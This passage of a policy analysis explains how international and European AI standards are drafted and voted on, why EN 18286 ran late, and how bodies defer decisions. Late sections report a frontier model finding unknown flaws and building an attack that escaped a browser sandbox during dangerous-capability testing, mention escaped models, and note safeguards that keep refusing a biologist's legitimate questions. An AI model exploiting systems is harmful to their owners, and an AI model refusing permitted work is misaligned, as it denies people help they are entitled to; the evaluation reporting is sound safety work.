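At ISO and IEC the text next becomes a committee draft, which member countries can comment on for 8 to 16 weeks. This is their main chance to change the technical content. The committee must respond to every comment, though it doesn't have to accept any of them. Within four weeks the secretariat compiles the comments and proposes a meeting, a revised draft or a move to the next stage. If it proposes going ahead without a meeting and at least two participating members object, the committee has to hold one.

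The committee circulates drafts until its chair decides there is consensus, and the chair has a lot of discretion. Opposition counts as sustained only if people maintain it in minuted meetings and represent an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide which interests those are. The leaders must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but they can record it and continue even if they fail. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating members may be enough. Objectors can appeal.

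If a consumer group is the only one to object, its objection could therefore be recorded in the minutes without changing the text of the standard. The rule is meant to prevent a single company from holding up a standard it would rather not follow.

### Enquiry, final vote and publication

The enquiry draft goes to every national body, including those that took no part in writing it, for a 12-week vote. ISO says national bodies use this time to collect comments from as many people as possible in their countries. A national body can't make its yes vote conditional on changes. A no vote counts only if it comes with technical reasons.

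A draft passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- At least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour.
- No more than one-quarter of all the votes are against.

If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it needs changes, the committee usually prepares a final draft for a six-week vote under the same two conditions. Nobody may change the technical content after that vote, and further comments wait until the next review. ISO or IEC then publishes the standard within six weeks.

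The offices of ISO and IEC cancel any project that hasn't reached the final vote within 36 months, though a project can get one extension of up to a year. The proposal ballot, one round of comments and the two votes take a total of 38 weeks at their default lengths, or less than nine months. That leaves most of the three years for writing the text and dealing with comments.

### A majority that isn't enough

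Suppose SC 42 puts a method for testing AI agents to an enquiry vote, and 39 countries vote as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 24 | 6 |
| Other national bodies | 3 | 6 |
| All votes | 27 | 12 |

The draft easily meets the first condition, because 80% of the participating members support it. But it fails the second, because 12 of the 39 votes, about 31%, are against it, and the limit is a quarter. Votes from countries that didn't help write the draft pushed the opposition over that limit.

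If three of the noes from other national bodies came without technical comments, those three don't count. That leaves nine against out of 36, which is exactly a quarter, and the draft passes. So a country that wants to stop a standard needs someone who can write a technical objection. Smaller countries may find it hard to spare an expert for a committee they don't take part in.

After a failed vote, the committee can revise the draft and hold another vote, go back to collecting comments, turn the text into a less formal document, or cancel the work.

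### How the European rules differ

| Stage | ISO/IEC | CEN-CENELEC, for a standard the Commission has requested |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Usually 12 weeks; two-thirds of participating members voting, plus experts from four or five countries | Weighted vote, plus a commitment from at least five countries |
| Working draft | No fixed length | No fixed length |
| Committee draft | 8–16 weeks for comments; the chair judges consensus | No separate period; drafts circulate until the chair judges consensus |
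| Public enquiry | 12 weeks; two-thirds of participating members for, at most a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks, or 16 with an extension; weighted vote |
| Final vote | 6 weeks; same majorities as the enquiry | 8 weeks; weighted vote |
| After approval | Publication within 6 weeks | Publication, then national adoption, normally within 6 months |

A European committee may skip the final vote if the enquiry vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* therefore advises members to vote yes at enquiry only if they would accept the draft unchanged. A country may vote no at this stage even if it likes most of the text. The committee can hold a second enquiry, but if that also shows no consensus, it has to abandon the standard or consider publishing the text in another form.

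A weighted vote at CEN requires 55% of the votes to be in favour, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of a separate set of weighted votes. JTC 21 belongs to both organisations, so each project follows the rules of whichever one leads it.

CEN's rule gives large countries much more power than ISO's rule, which counts Malta's vote the same as Germany's. If all 34 CEN members voted and only Germany, France, Italy and Spain opposed a draft, it would fail despite winning 88% of the votes, because the 30 countries supporting it have only about 59% of the members' population. Four votes against out of 34 would be far too few to block a draft at ISO.

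CEN also counts votes on requested standards twice, once for all its members and once for the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU's single market with some of its neighbours. CEN's *Voting policy* attributes the separate rules for requested work to a 2022 EU regulation, and CEN-CENELEC (2023) introduced them on 10 July 2023. If the EEA members approve a draft, it passes even if the wider membership rejects it. If only the EEA count fails, CEN's Technical Board looks for a compromise, and without one the EEA members decide. Experts from members outside the EEA, such as Britain and Turkey, can help write a European AI standard, but their countries can't pass or block it against the EEA members' vote.

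Once work on a European standard has begun, national bodies may not publish a standard of their own that could conflict with it, unless the Technical Board makes an exception. When the European text is ready, they must adopt it unchanged and withdraw conflicting standards. This prevents 34 different sets of rules, but it also means a country can't easily fill the gap with a national standard when the European one is late.

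### What the Commission does before and after

When the Commission requests a harmonised standard, it specifies which legal requirements the standard should cover. The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC vote on whether to accept the request. The drafters add an annex that matches the clauses of the standard to articles of the law.

Companies get the presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has assessed the published text and cited it in the Official Journal. JTC 21 therefore has to satisfy both the countries that vote on a draft and the Commission, which can make the standard far less useful by declining to cite it.

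### EN 18286 from request to citation

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first standard to complete all these steps for the AI Act. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and originally wanted them by 30 April 2025. The public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025 (Longterm Wiki), and the final vote closed on 11 June 2026 (project record in CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert gives the dates of adoption and citation.

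| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission issues its request | – |
| 30 April 2025 | Original due date | About 23 months |
| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry opens | 6 months |
| About 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry closes | 84 days |
| About 16 April 2026 | Final vote opens | 84 days |
| 11 June 2026 | Final vote closes | 56 days |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 31 days |
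| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites it | 94 days |

The two approximate dates are based on the normal lengths of 12 weeks for the enquiry and eight weeks for the vote. If a member obtained the four-week extension, the enquiry closed in February and the committee had only eight weeks to deal with comments. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June, presumably because the vote closed then. The standard had come out by 24 July, according to *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), an announcement from BSI, the British standards body.

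It took 349 days to get from the opening of the enquiry to the citation. The two votes took about 140 of those days, and the committee may not formally discuss a text at its official meetings while countries are voting on it. The Commission's assessment and the citation took another 94 days, over the summer.

The longest period was the roughly 29 months between the request and the public enquiry, which made up more than 70% of the whole time. Not all of it went into drafting, because CEN and CENELEC first had to accept the request and decide which standards to write. The standard was already six months late when the enquiry began. Skipping the final vote would have saved eight weeks and some of the preparation for it, which is little compared with the delay of more than 14 months at adoption.

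Late changes are also hard to make. A committee can respond to a new development while it deals with enquiry comments, but after the final vote it can normally correct only obvious editorial errors. The Technical Board may allow limited technical changes in exceptional cases, to prevent a deficient standard. After publication, an amendment must go through the same procedure as the original text, although the Board can shorten the periods in urgent cases.

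### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that "This standard changes everything". The standard may well make compliance clearer for a company that sells hiring software, but it has little to do with frontier models as such.

To run such a system under the enquiry draft, a provider has to identify the legal requirements that apply to it, assign responsibilities, make sure its staff are competent, and document what it does. It also needs procedures for design, data, suppliers, changes to the AI system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. One annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the AI system could affect.

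The draft also has a clause on verification and validation, meaning checks that a system meets its requirements and suits its purpose. The clause concerns organisational process, and the standard doesn't specify which tasks an evaluator should give a frontier model, how many attempts to allow or which results are worrying. A company could therefore follow the standard fully without knowing whether its model can break into a network.

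Even for high-risk systems, EN 18286 is only part of what a provider needs. Its enquiry draft referred readers to prEN 18228, the risk management standard, for more on fundamental rights, and at that point prEN 18228 was itself still a working draft. ("prEN" marks a European standard that isn't finished.)

The scope of the presumption of conformity may also need checking. The European Commission's amended request describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but quality management is in Article 17. The request predates the 2026 changes to the Act, so the wording may have changed since. A company that relies on EN 18286 should read the decision that cites the standard rather than assume the presumption covers all of it.

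### What was still unfinished in December 2026

EN 18286 deals with one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. There is no sign that the Official Journal had cited any other standard by the start of December 2026, which would leave nine areas without a cited standard.

Counting unfinished standards is harder, because one area can need several and the latest public list is from July. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists nine unfinished European standards whose titles match the requested areas. They cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets, conformity assessment and the accuracy of computer vision. Some may have advanced since, but CEN and CENELEC seem unlikely to have the standards available by the end of 2026, the target given in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision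 to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

EN 18286's timeline gives a rough estimate of when other standards might be ready. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft on logging, was on sale in an edition dated 1 July 2026, so it had probably reached public enquiry by then. If it takes as long as EN 18286 did to go from enquiry to citation, it should be cited around the middle of 2027, a few months before the first of the postponed duties for high-risk systems takes effect in December 2027. A draft that started its enquiry in 2027 could easily miss that date.

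### Formal work on testing

SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité. JTC 21 had published 18 and was working on 35. Only a few of the main projects concern how to test or measure an AI system.

| Project | Subject | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | Under development |
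| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating the accuracy of systems that process language | Under development |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Performance in classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | Under development |
| prEN 18281 (JTC 21) | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | Under development |
| prEN 18288 (JTC 21) | Classifying the tasks of computer vision | Under development |

A standard "under development" can be at any stage from an accepted proposal to a final vote. One of the six, prEN 18288, can be dated more precisely because CYS, the Cypriot standards body, listed it for public enquiry in July.

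Most of these titles describe systems with a fairly narrow job, such as sorting images or recommending products. An evaluator can compare their output with a correct answer and count the mistakes. This method works less well for an agent that spends hours attacking a simulated network, whose results depend on its tools, its token limit and whether it cheated.

The language standard is closer to what frontier models do, and the series on testing AI has the broadest title, so either could be useful to people who evaluate these models. But none of the titles mentions general-purpose models, agents or dangerous capabilities. SC 42 is also working on guidance about risks in generative AI and on a common set of data for reporting AI incidents. The incident work doesn't cover tests, but it could help bodies such as the AI Office compare reports from different companies.

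### Starting with a technical specification

When a subject is still changing, a committee can take the quicker route of publishing a technical specification, a less binding document that can later become a full standard. At ISO and IEC, a technical specification needs no public enquiry. After the proposal vote, a two-thirds majority of participating members can approve it in an eight-week ballot. The two votes take 20 weeks in total at their default lengths.

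A European specification has a 12-week vote and normally doesn't stop countries from publishing their own standards. Two specifications can compete with each other, which seems sensible when experts don't yet know which test works best. The committee has to review a specification within three years, compared with five for a European standard. But only a full European standard can become a harmonised one, so companies get no presumption of conformity from following a specification.

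ETSI, the third European standards organisation, published its AI security requirements as a technical specification first, which let people use them before the formal standard was ready. The specification, TS 104 223, came out in 2025 and built on a British government code of practice. ETSI then developed it into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which national standards organisations approved.

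EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements to protect AI models and systems from threats such as tampering with their training data. It is separate from prEN 18282, the cybersecurity standard that JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act. EN 304 223 covers attacks on AI, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can carry out an attack itself would need another method.

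## Why agreement takes so long

EN 18286 spent most of its time in drafting, where experts can argue over a text without a separate time limit. Economists call such an argument a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its own text until one gives in.

### The cost of holding out

*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) was the first paper to model a standards committee this way. In a simple version, two sides each want their own text and can neither compromise nor pay each other to give in. Every month without agreement costs each side *c*, and winning is worth *v* more than losing.

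Suppose each side gives in at a steady rate λ, so that its chance of doing so in a short time dt is λ·dt. A side that holds out for that time pays c·dt, and it gains *v* if the other side happens to give in. In equilibrium the cost and the expected gain must be equal, because otherwise a side would either never give in or do so at once. So

c·dt = v·λ·dt, which gives λ = c/v

Either side can end the dispute, so it ends at a rate of 2c/v, and the expected delay is

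1 / (2c/v) = v/(2c)

If a month of waiting costs c = 1 and winning is worth v = 24, the expected delay is 12 months. Doubling v to 48 doubles the expected delay to 24 months.

These are averages, and individual disputes vary a lot. The chance that a dispute is still going after *t* months is e^(−2ct/v). With v = 24, half of all disputes end within about eight months, but 5% last more than three years, the point at which ISO and IEC normally cancel a project.

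In the model, the contest is also wasteful. Each side wins half the time, which is worth v/2 on average, and each expects to lose v/2 by waiting. A coin toss on the first day would give them the same chances of winning without that loss. Farrell and Saloner still found that committees do better overall than leaving the choice to the market. Committees are slower but more likely to get everyone to use the same standard.

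Agreement can also come without any delay. If everyone expects one side never to give in, the other does best to concede immediately. In the computer industry, IBM may once have been the side expected not to give in, according to *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009 working paper; final version published in 2012).

### When waiting selects the better text

In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a committee that waits for one side to give in ends up with the better proposal, whereas a coin toss could pick the worse one. Each side privately knows how good its own proposal is and gains more from winning if that proposal is better. The side with the weaker proposal therefore gives in first.

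How much this costs depends on vested interest, which they define as

s = (winner's share − loser's share) / loser's share

If the quality of proposals is spread evenly between 0 and 1, their solution simplifies. When the side with the weaker proposal, of quality *q*, gives in, the fraction of the standard's value that the delay hasn't used up is

(1 − q²)^s

Suppose the winner gets twice as much as the loser, so s = 1. If the weaker proposal has a quality of 0.3, the delay uses up 9% of the value. If its quality is 0.9, the delay uses up 81%, even though the winning proposal can be only slightly better. If the winner instead gets just 10% more than the loser, the loss at a quality of 0.9 falls to about 15%.

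A long fight between two proposals is least worthwhile when both are good. Farrell and Simcoe suggest letting the contest run for a while and then choosing at random, or giving the casting vote to a neutral participant, even one who can't judge the proposals. Committees can also reduce what the winner gains, for instance through patent-licensing rules.

This case for delay assumes that only quality makes a side willing to wait. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms often want a standard sooner than large ones do, so the process may favour large firms' proposals. In a dispute over an AI standard, a company with salaried standards staff can probably also hold out longer than a consumer group on a small grant, regardless of whose proposal is better.

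### Evidence from Internet standards

The theory predicts that committees slow down as the commercial stakes rise. Simcoe (2012) tested this in *Standard Setting Committees* using the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards used to run the Internet. IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus", and as in ISO, the chair judges when they have reached it.

Simcoe's 2010 draft of the article covers 3,521 proposals submitted to working groups between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest by the share of email addresses on each group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. The private sector's share of IETF participants rose from roughly 50% in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001.

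Commercial groups might also be slow because their technology is complicated. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with the IETF's other kind of document, which goes through the same publication process but doesn't become an endorsed standard. Companies have much less reason to fight over these documents, but a difficult subject or a slow chair should delay them just as much. He measured how the difference in delay between the two kinds of document changed as a group became more commercial.

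Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. A rise of 30 points added 234 days, or about eight months, and the average standard took 774 days. Comparing only documents from the same working group lowered the estimate to 5.4 days per point, or a little over five months for the same rise. Proposals with academic or non-profit authors took about five additional months, perhaps because these authors had less to offer in a bargain. That estimate was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant in the comparison within groups.

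Conflict was probably not the main reason the IETF slowed down. The time to finish a standard grew by 49 days a year, but the time to finish other documents, which people had little to gain by blocking, also grew by 31 days a year. On those figures, more than 60% of the slowdown in standards was common to both kinds of document.

The study has other limits. An email address is a rough guide to what someone wants from a standard, and authors could move a controversial proposal off the standards track, which would hide some of the conflict. A statistical correction for such moves gave a larger but less precise estimate of 12.3 days per point. The IETF mostly sets standards for how machines connect, and almost any common standard for that is better than none. For AI, however, a consumer group may reasonably prefer no standard to a weak one that gives companies a legal advantage.

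### Is AI slower than other subjects?

Standards are delayed in other fields too, though people often take the AI Act standards as proof that committees can't cope with AI. Adam Leon Smith, in a newsletter on the AI Act standards, points out that the revision of the European cement standard has dragged on for more than a decade, though he suggests that AI may be a little harder to standardise than cement. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an outside assessor. Smith also lists delays in medical devices and machinery.

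He chose these examples because they were late, so they can't show how long a standard normally takes. The Commission's evaluation of the system gives an average, which a Council of the European Union document breaks down by stage, from preparing the request to citing the standard in the Official Journal.

| Stage | Responsible | Average in the evaluation | Before the 2012 regulation on standards |
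|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | Commission | 1.7 years | 0.8–1 year |
| Accepting the request | Standards organisations | 0.1 years | 0.4 years |
| Drafting | Standards organisations, with legal checks | 3.1 years | 2.9–5 years |
| Submitting the finished standard | Standards organisations | 0.3 years | 5.4 years |
| Citing it | Commission | 0.9 years | Not available |
| Total | | 6.1 years | 9.5–11.8 years |

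A standard takes an average of 4.4 years to go from the adoption of the request to citation. EN 18286, the first AI standard, took about 3.4 years, roughly a year less than average. It was still late because its deadline allowed only 23 months, and drafting alone takes an average of 37 months.

One standard isn't a fair sample, especially since it was the first of its group to finish. JTC 21 had existed for almost two years when it received the request, which may have given it a head start. The other AI Act standards will have taken longer than average if the Official Journal hasn't cited them by about October 2027.

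Drafting may be no faster than it was before 2012, because 3.1 years is near the bottom of the Commission's estimated range for that earlier period. Most of the overall improvement came from submitting finished standards sooner.

### Explanations for the AI delay

The AI Act's late arrival explains only part of the delay. The Commission requested the standards the year before the Act became law and later amended the request, so drafters had to begin with requirements that lawmakers could still change. But they had the final law for more than a year before the first public enquiry opened.

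Smith thinks agreement has been slow because the Commission asked for standards on new subjects, where there was no established practice to write down. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the quality management standard supports him. His explanation also fits the fact that the standard on quality management, a familiar subject for standards bodies, was finished first, although even that one was late.

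He also mentions the standards organisations' limited resources. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) calls the cost of taking part significant and says the technical experts are ageing. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium or large company spends $50,000 a year on each standards organisation it joins. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wants tax incentives for companies that take part and funding for smaller ones. These sources make a shortage of experts plausible, but none of them measures how many months it delayed JTC 21.

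JTC 21's size is another common explanation. Smith calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and CEN-CENELEC makes a similar claim about the range of organisations taking part. A larger committee usually has more comments to answer, but its members aren't necessarily more stubborn. In Simcoe's model, each member of a very large committee has only a small chance of winning and so less reason to hold out.

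Conflict of interest is the hardest cause to check. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the technology industry dominates JTC 21, but domination would not by itself explain a delay. In the attrition model, a side that clearly can't be beaten wins quickly, and disputes last longest between evenly matched sides. Simcoe could study the IETF because its mailing lists and drafts are public, but JTC 21's minutes and working documents are closed, so outsiders can't tell whether its members spent their time arguing over the text or solving technical problems.

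The standards organisations blame much of the delay on the Commission's legal checks. CEN and CENELEC wrote *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* after politicians spoke in March 2026 of an eight-year average. It compares harmonised standards with ordinary ones, which don't need these checks. Its figures cover only drafting.

| Origin of the text | Harmonised | Ordinary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
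| Written in Europe | 3.1 years | 2.6 years | 0.5 years |
| Based on ISO or IEC work | 4.4 years | 2.7 years | 1.8 years |

CEN and CENELEC conclude that harmonised standards take longer mainly because of the checks and the citation procedure. The comparison is useful, but harmonised and ordinary standards differ in more than legal checks. A harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, so companies and their critics have more at stake in the wording, and the attrition model would predict a longer dispute even without any checks. CEN and CENELEC also have an interest in blaming the Commission. Even ordinary European standards take more than two and a half years to draft.

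Industry makes a similar complaint. *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024), by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, objects to very detailed requests and tight timelines that put pressure on experts. It adds that the Commission often challenges or refuses standards that meet its requests. The Commission's evaluation points instead to recurring quality problems in the drafts and to controls that court rulings have made necessary. Both could be right, since a poor draft needs more rounds of checking.

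For the AI Act, the timing of the checks probably mattered more than their length. The Commission's critical review of the drafts in February 2025 came only two months before the original deadline. The final assessment and citation of EN 18286 then took about three months, compared with the usual 11 or so.

### The shortcut of October 2025

In October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC called an exceptional package of measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry.

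The Boards also decided that a standard could skip the final vote and go to publication after a positive enquiry. JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. For EN 18286, handling comments and holding the final vote took about 20 weeks.

A small group should be able to write faster because fewer people have to agree on each sentence. But it can't add expertise, since its members come from the same committee, and working on these six drafts leaves them less time for other work.

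The treatment of comments is more worrying. Normally a European committee may skip the final vote only if it accepts no technical changes. Under the package, a consumer group could point out a serious flaw during the enquiry, and companies could still gain a legal advantage from the flawed text. The committee would promise to consider the flaw later, but by then companies would have built their procedures around the first version and would have reason to resist changes.

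CEN-CENELEC replies that the enquiry stays open to every national member and interested party, and that countries can still reject a draft. It says the measure is temporary and that it consulted the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. This is a reasonable defence of the drafting group, but it is less convincing on the comments, because a country that likes most of a draft must choose between accepting a flaw and delaying the whole standard.

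EN 18286 went through a final vote after all, and the other standards will probably miss the package's target of the end of 2026.

### From six years to four

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed new rules to replace the 2012 regulation. It estimates that they would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026) reports that the rules would cover standards written at the Commission's request, about 3,650 of the 27,000 in force. The Commission named artificial intelligence as one of the key technologies for which Europe still lacks its own standards.

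The proposal would set shorter maximum deadlines. Eunews adds that the Commission would track progress on a digital platform and could send some requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which it can't do now. According to the 2025 evaluation, this restriction may leave the three with little incentive to work faster, and there are few alternatives when they don't deliver a standard.

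Deadlines for drafters can't achieve most of the promised cut from 6.1 years to four. Faster drafting alone would have to shorten that stage from 3.1 years to one. Drafting harmonised standards as fast as ordinary ones would save half a year. Most of the other 1.6 years would have to come from the two stages the Commission controls, which now take 2.6 years in total. CEN and CENELEC report that the time for citation has already fallen to 0.7 years in 2026. EESC (2026), from the EU's committee of employers, workers and civil society, summarises a March hearing at which the head of the Commission's standards unit spoke of shared responsibility for making the system more responsive.

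A deadline also needs a consequence because, as Farrell and Simcoe note, the sides can start again if nothing happens when time runs out. The proposal addresses this by clarifying the use of common specifications, technical rules that the Commission can adopt when a standard isn't ready, according to The Brussels Times. This resembles the neutral tie-breaker in Farrell and Simcoe's model, except that the Commission doesn't choose at random. A side that expects the Commission's text to suit it better than a compromise would therefore have a reason to wait for the deadline.

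The Commission would also let companies use interim results to show that they comply with a law while the full standard is still in preparation. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice* reports that the aim is to get innovative products to market sooner. Interim results would help companies that need an answer now, but they would also lower *c*, the cost of waiting, and in the attrition model a lower *c* means a longer wait for the final text.

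CEN and CENELEC support making the system faster but say that parts of the proposal could weaken it. In Area C's *Europa, necessario sistema di normazione solido e non frammentato*, they ask lawmakers to protect the independence of standards work and to build on existing structures rather than create parallel routes. Industry groups had made the same objection to an earlier proposal. Their *Joint statement on the Commission's proposal on Common Specifications* warned of a "parallel structure".

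They have a point, because a company facing two competing sets of rules might be no better off than one waiting for a single set. Experts are also scarce, and a second organisation would probably recruit from the same people. But when an AI standard from CEN and CENELEC is late, companies currently have no other text that gives them the same legal protection. The proposal would end the two bodies' exclusive role. The Commission says it would keep its partnership with the standards organisations and use outside specifications only under defined conditions.

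## Deferral and referral: when a body chooses not to decide yet

The delay of more than 14 months to EN 18286 was unintended. The standards for general-purpose models will come even later, but the Commission chose to wait for those. A body that deliberately postpones a decision may be waiting for experience, more evidence or another body's answer. It can also make a provisional decision and revise it later. The harm caused by waiting depends largely on which rules apply in the meantime.

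### Waiting for experience

The Commission wanted to test the code of practice for general-purpose models and gather feedback on its use before requesting standards for those models, according to Bertuzzi's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (2025). Bertuzzi warned that companies could lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay", but adds "as applicable" for general-purpose models. This could mean that the Commission may decide whether standards for these models are needed at all, or only that different duties apply to different models.

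The Commission doesn't seem to have published its reasons for waiting. Its *General FAQ* on AI standards doesn't explain why general-purpose models come later.

There is still a good case for waiting, because a published standard is slow to change. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier went from 5% to saturation in 14 months, so a committee that had started in 2025 might have written its requirements around tests that no longer worked. The code is easier to revise, and the Commission left room for later monitoring, evaluation and adaptation when it found the code adequate (Digital Policy Alert). But if models keep changing this fast, the same argument will apply equally in 2030, so the Commission can't use it to decide when to stop waiting.

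Someone also has to collect the experience. Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that in February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce of companies that had signed the code. Its stated aim is to help signatories apply the code coherently. The taskforce would be a natural place to learn what works, though its members are the companies that the future standards would bind.

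AI comes first among the five priorities in the Commission's 2026 work programme for standards, which CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed in April. But there is no public sign that the Commission had requested standards for general-purpose models by the start of December. If it requested them in January 2027 and they took the average 4.4 years from request to citation, the Official Journal would cite them in 2031. If they moved at the pace of EN 18286, it would cite them in mid-2030.

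Preparing a request takes the Commission another 1.7 years on average. It could do much of that work while it tests the code, because a draft request doesn't oblige it to go ahead.

### Postponing to a fixed date

EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, but they didn't make the new dates depend on either. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to count on another extension.

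With fixed dates, companies can plan and standards committees gain nothing by finishing late. But the duties may start before all the standards are ready.

Postponing the duties to allow more time for standards may also exempt some products permanently. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could start selling a hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling the same model for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems for public authorities have a separate rule.

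### Asking for more evidence

Arab48 (2026) reports that six weeks after sending its first binding information requests, the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than thirty companies, some of them Chinese. It stresses that a request doesn't establish a violation. The Commission sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. Follow-up questions are reasonable when companies' answers lack detail. But a regulator can keep asking questions indefinitely, and outsiders can't tell whether it is making progress unless they know what it is trying to find out.

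OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, can seek more evidence before deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The group reviews automated test results against scores fixed in advance. It may then conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a "deep dive", which can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

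In August 2026 OpenAI had to answer such a question about GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal.

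OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level. It then gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so its staff built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. These were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working on them, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

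Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. One of these escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026), 25 days after saying it couldn't rule that level out.

The extra tests were worth waiting for because they matched the Critical threshold much better than the perfect ExploitBench score did. ExploitBench starts from known flaws, while the definition of Critical concerns finding unknown ones.

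### Passing the question on

A referral makes sense when the other body has knowledge or powers that the first lacks. The Scientific Panel, for example, passed its questions about escaped models to the AI Office, which could require the companies to answer. OpenAI asked government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra, but kept the decision for itself.

Standards bodies have found it harder to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. Pouget and Zuhdi's *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (2024) reports that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for such risks because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority. The consumer group ANEC and the digital rights group EDRi also wanted these decisions to stay with democratic institutions.

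Standards committees were probably right to be reluctant to set limits. An engineer on a committee can say how to measure the difference between a hiring system's scores for men and women, but has no special claim to decide how large a difference is tolerable. But a committee's refusal to decide doesn't give anyone else the job, and when Pouget and Zuhdi wrote, developers, auditors and national inspectors had to work it out for themselves.

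They suggested that the Commission take over by issuing guidelines or common specifications. For job evaluations, for example, it might require further investigation whenever scores differed consistently by 20 percent between protected groups, and set a much lower threshold for access to medical care. The Commission has already been that precise about tests that diagnose HIV, specifying how many experiments to run, who should carry them out and what results the tests must achieve. The value judgement is harder for fundamental rights, which courts in different EU countries treat differently. That is a good reason to refer the question to a body that can be held accountable for its choice.

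### Deciding provisionally

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company wasn't sure whether the model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, which is roughly its threshold for High capability in that field, but it treated the model as High anyway. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* describes this as a precaution in the absence of "definitive evidence". According to Fortune (2025), an OpenAI researcher said that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". The protections included refusing dangerous requests and sending suspicious ones to experts.

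*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. But *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the release, objected that OpenAI's standard for High security was vague and that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

OpenAI used almost the same words about "definitive evidence" when it classified GPT-5's reasoning model as High. Provisional decisions risk being repeated like this because, once the safeguards exist, applying them to the next model takes relatively little work, and finding out whether they are needed may take more. That is tolerable if the safeguards rarely get in anyone's way, but worse for a biologist whose legitimate questions the model keeps refusing.

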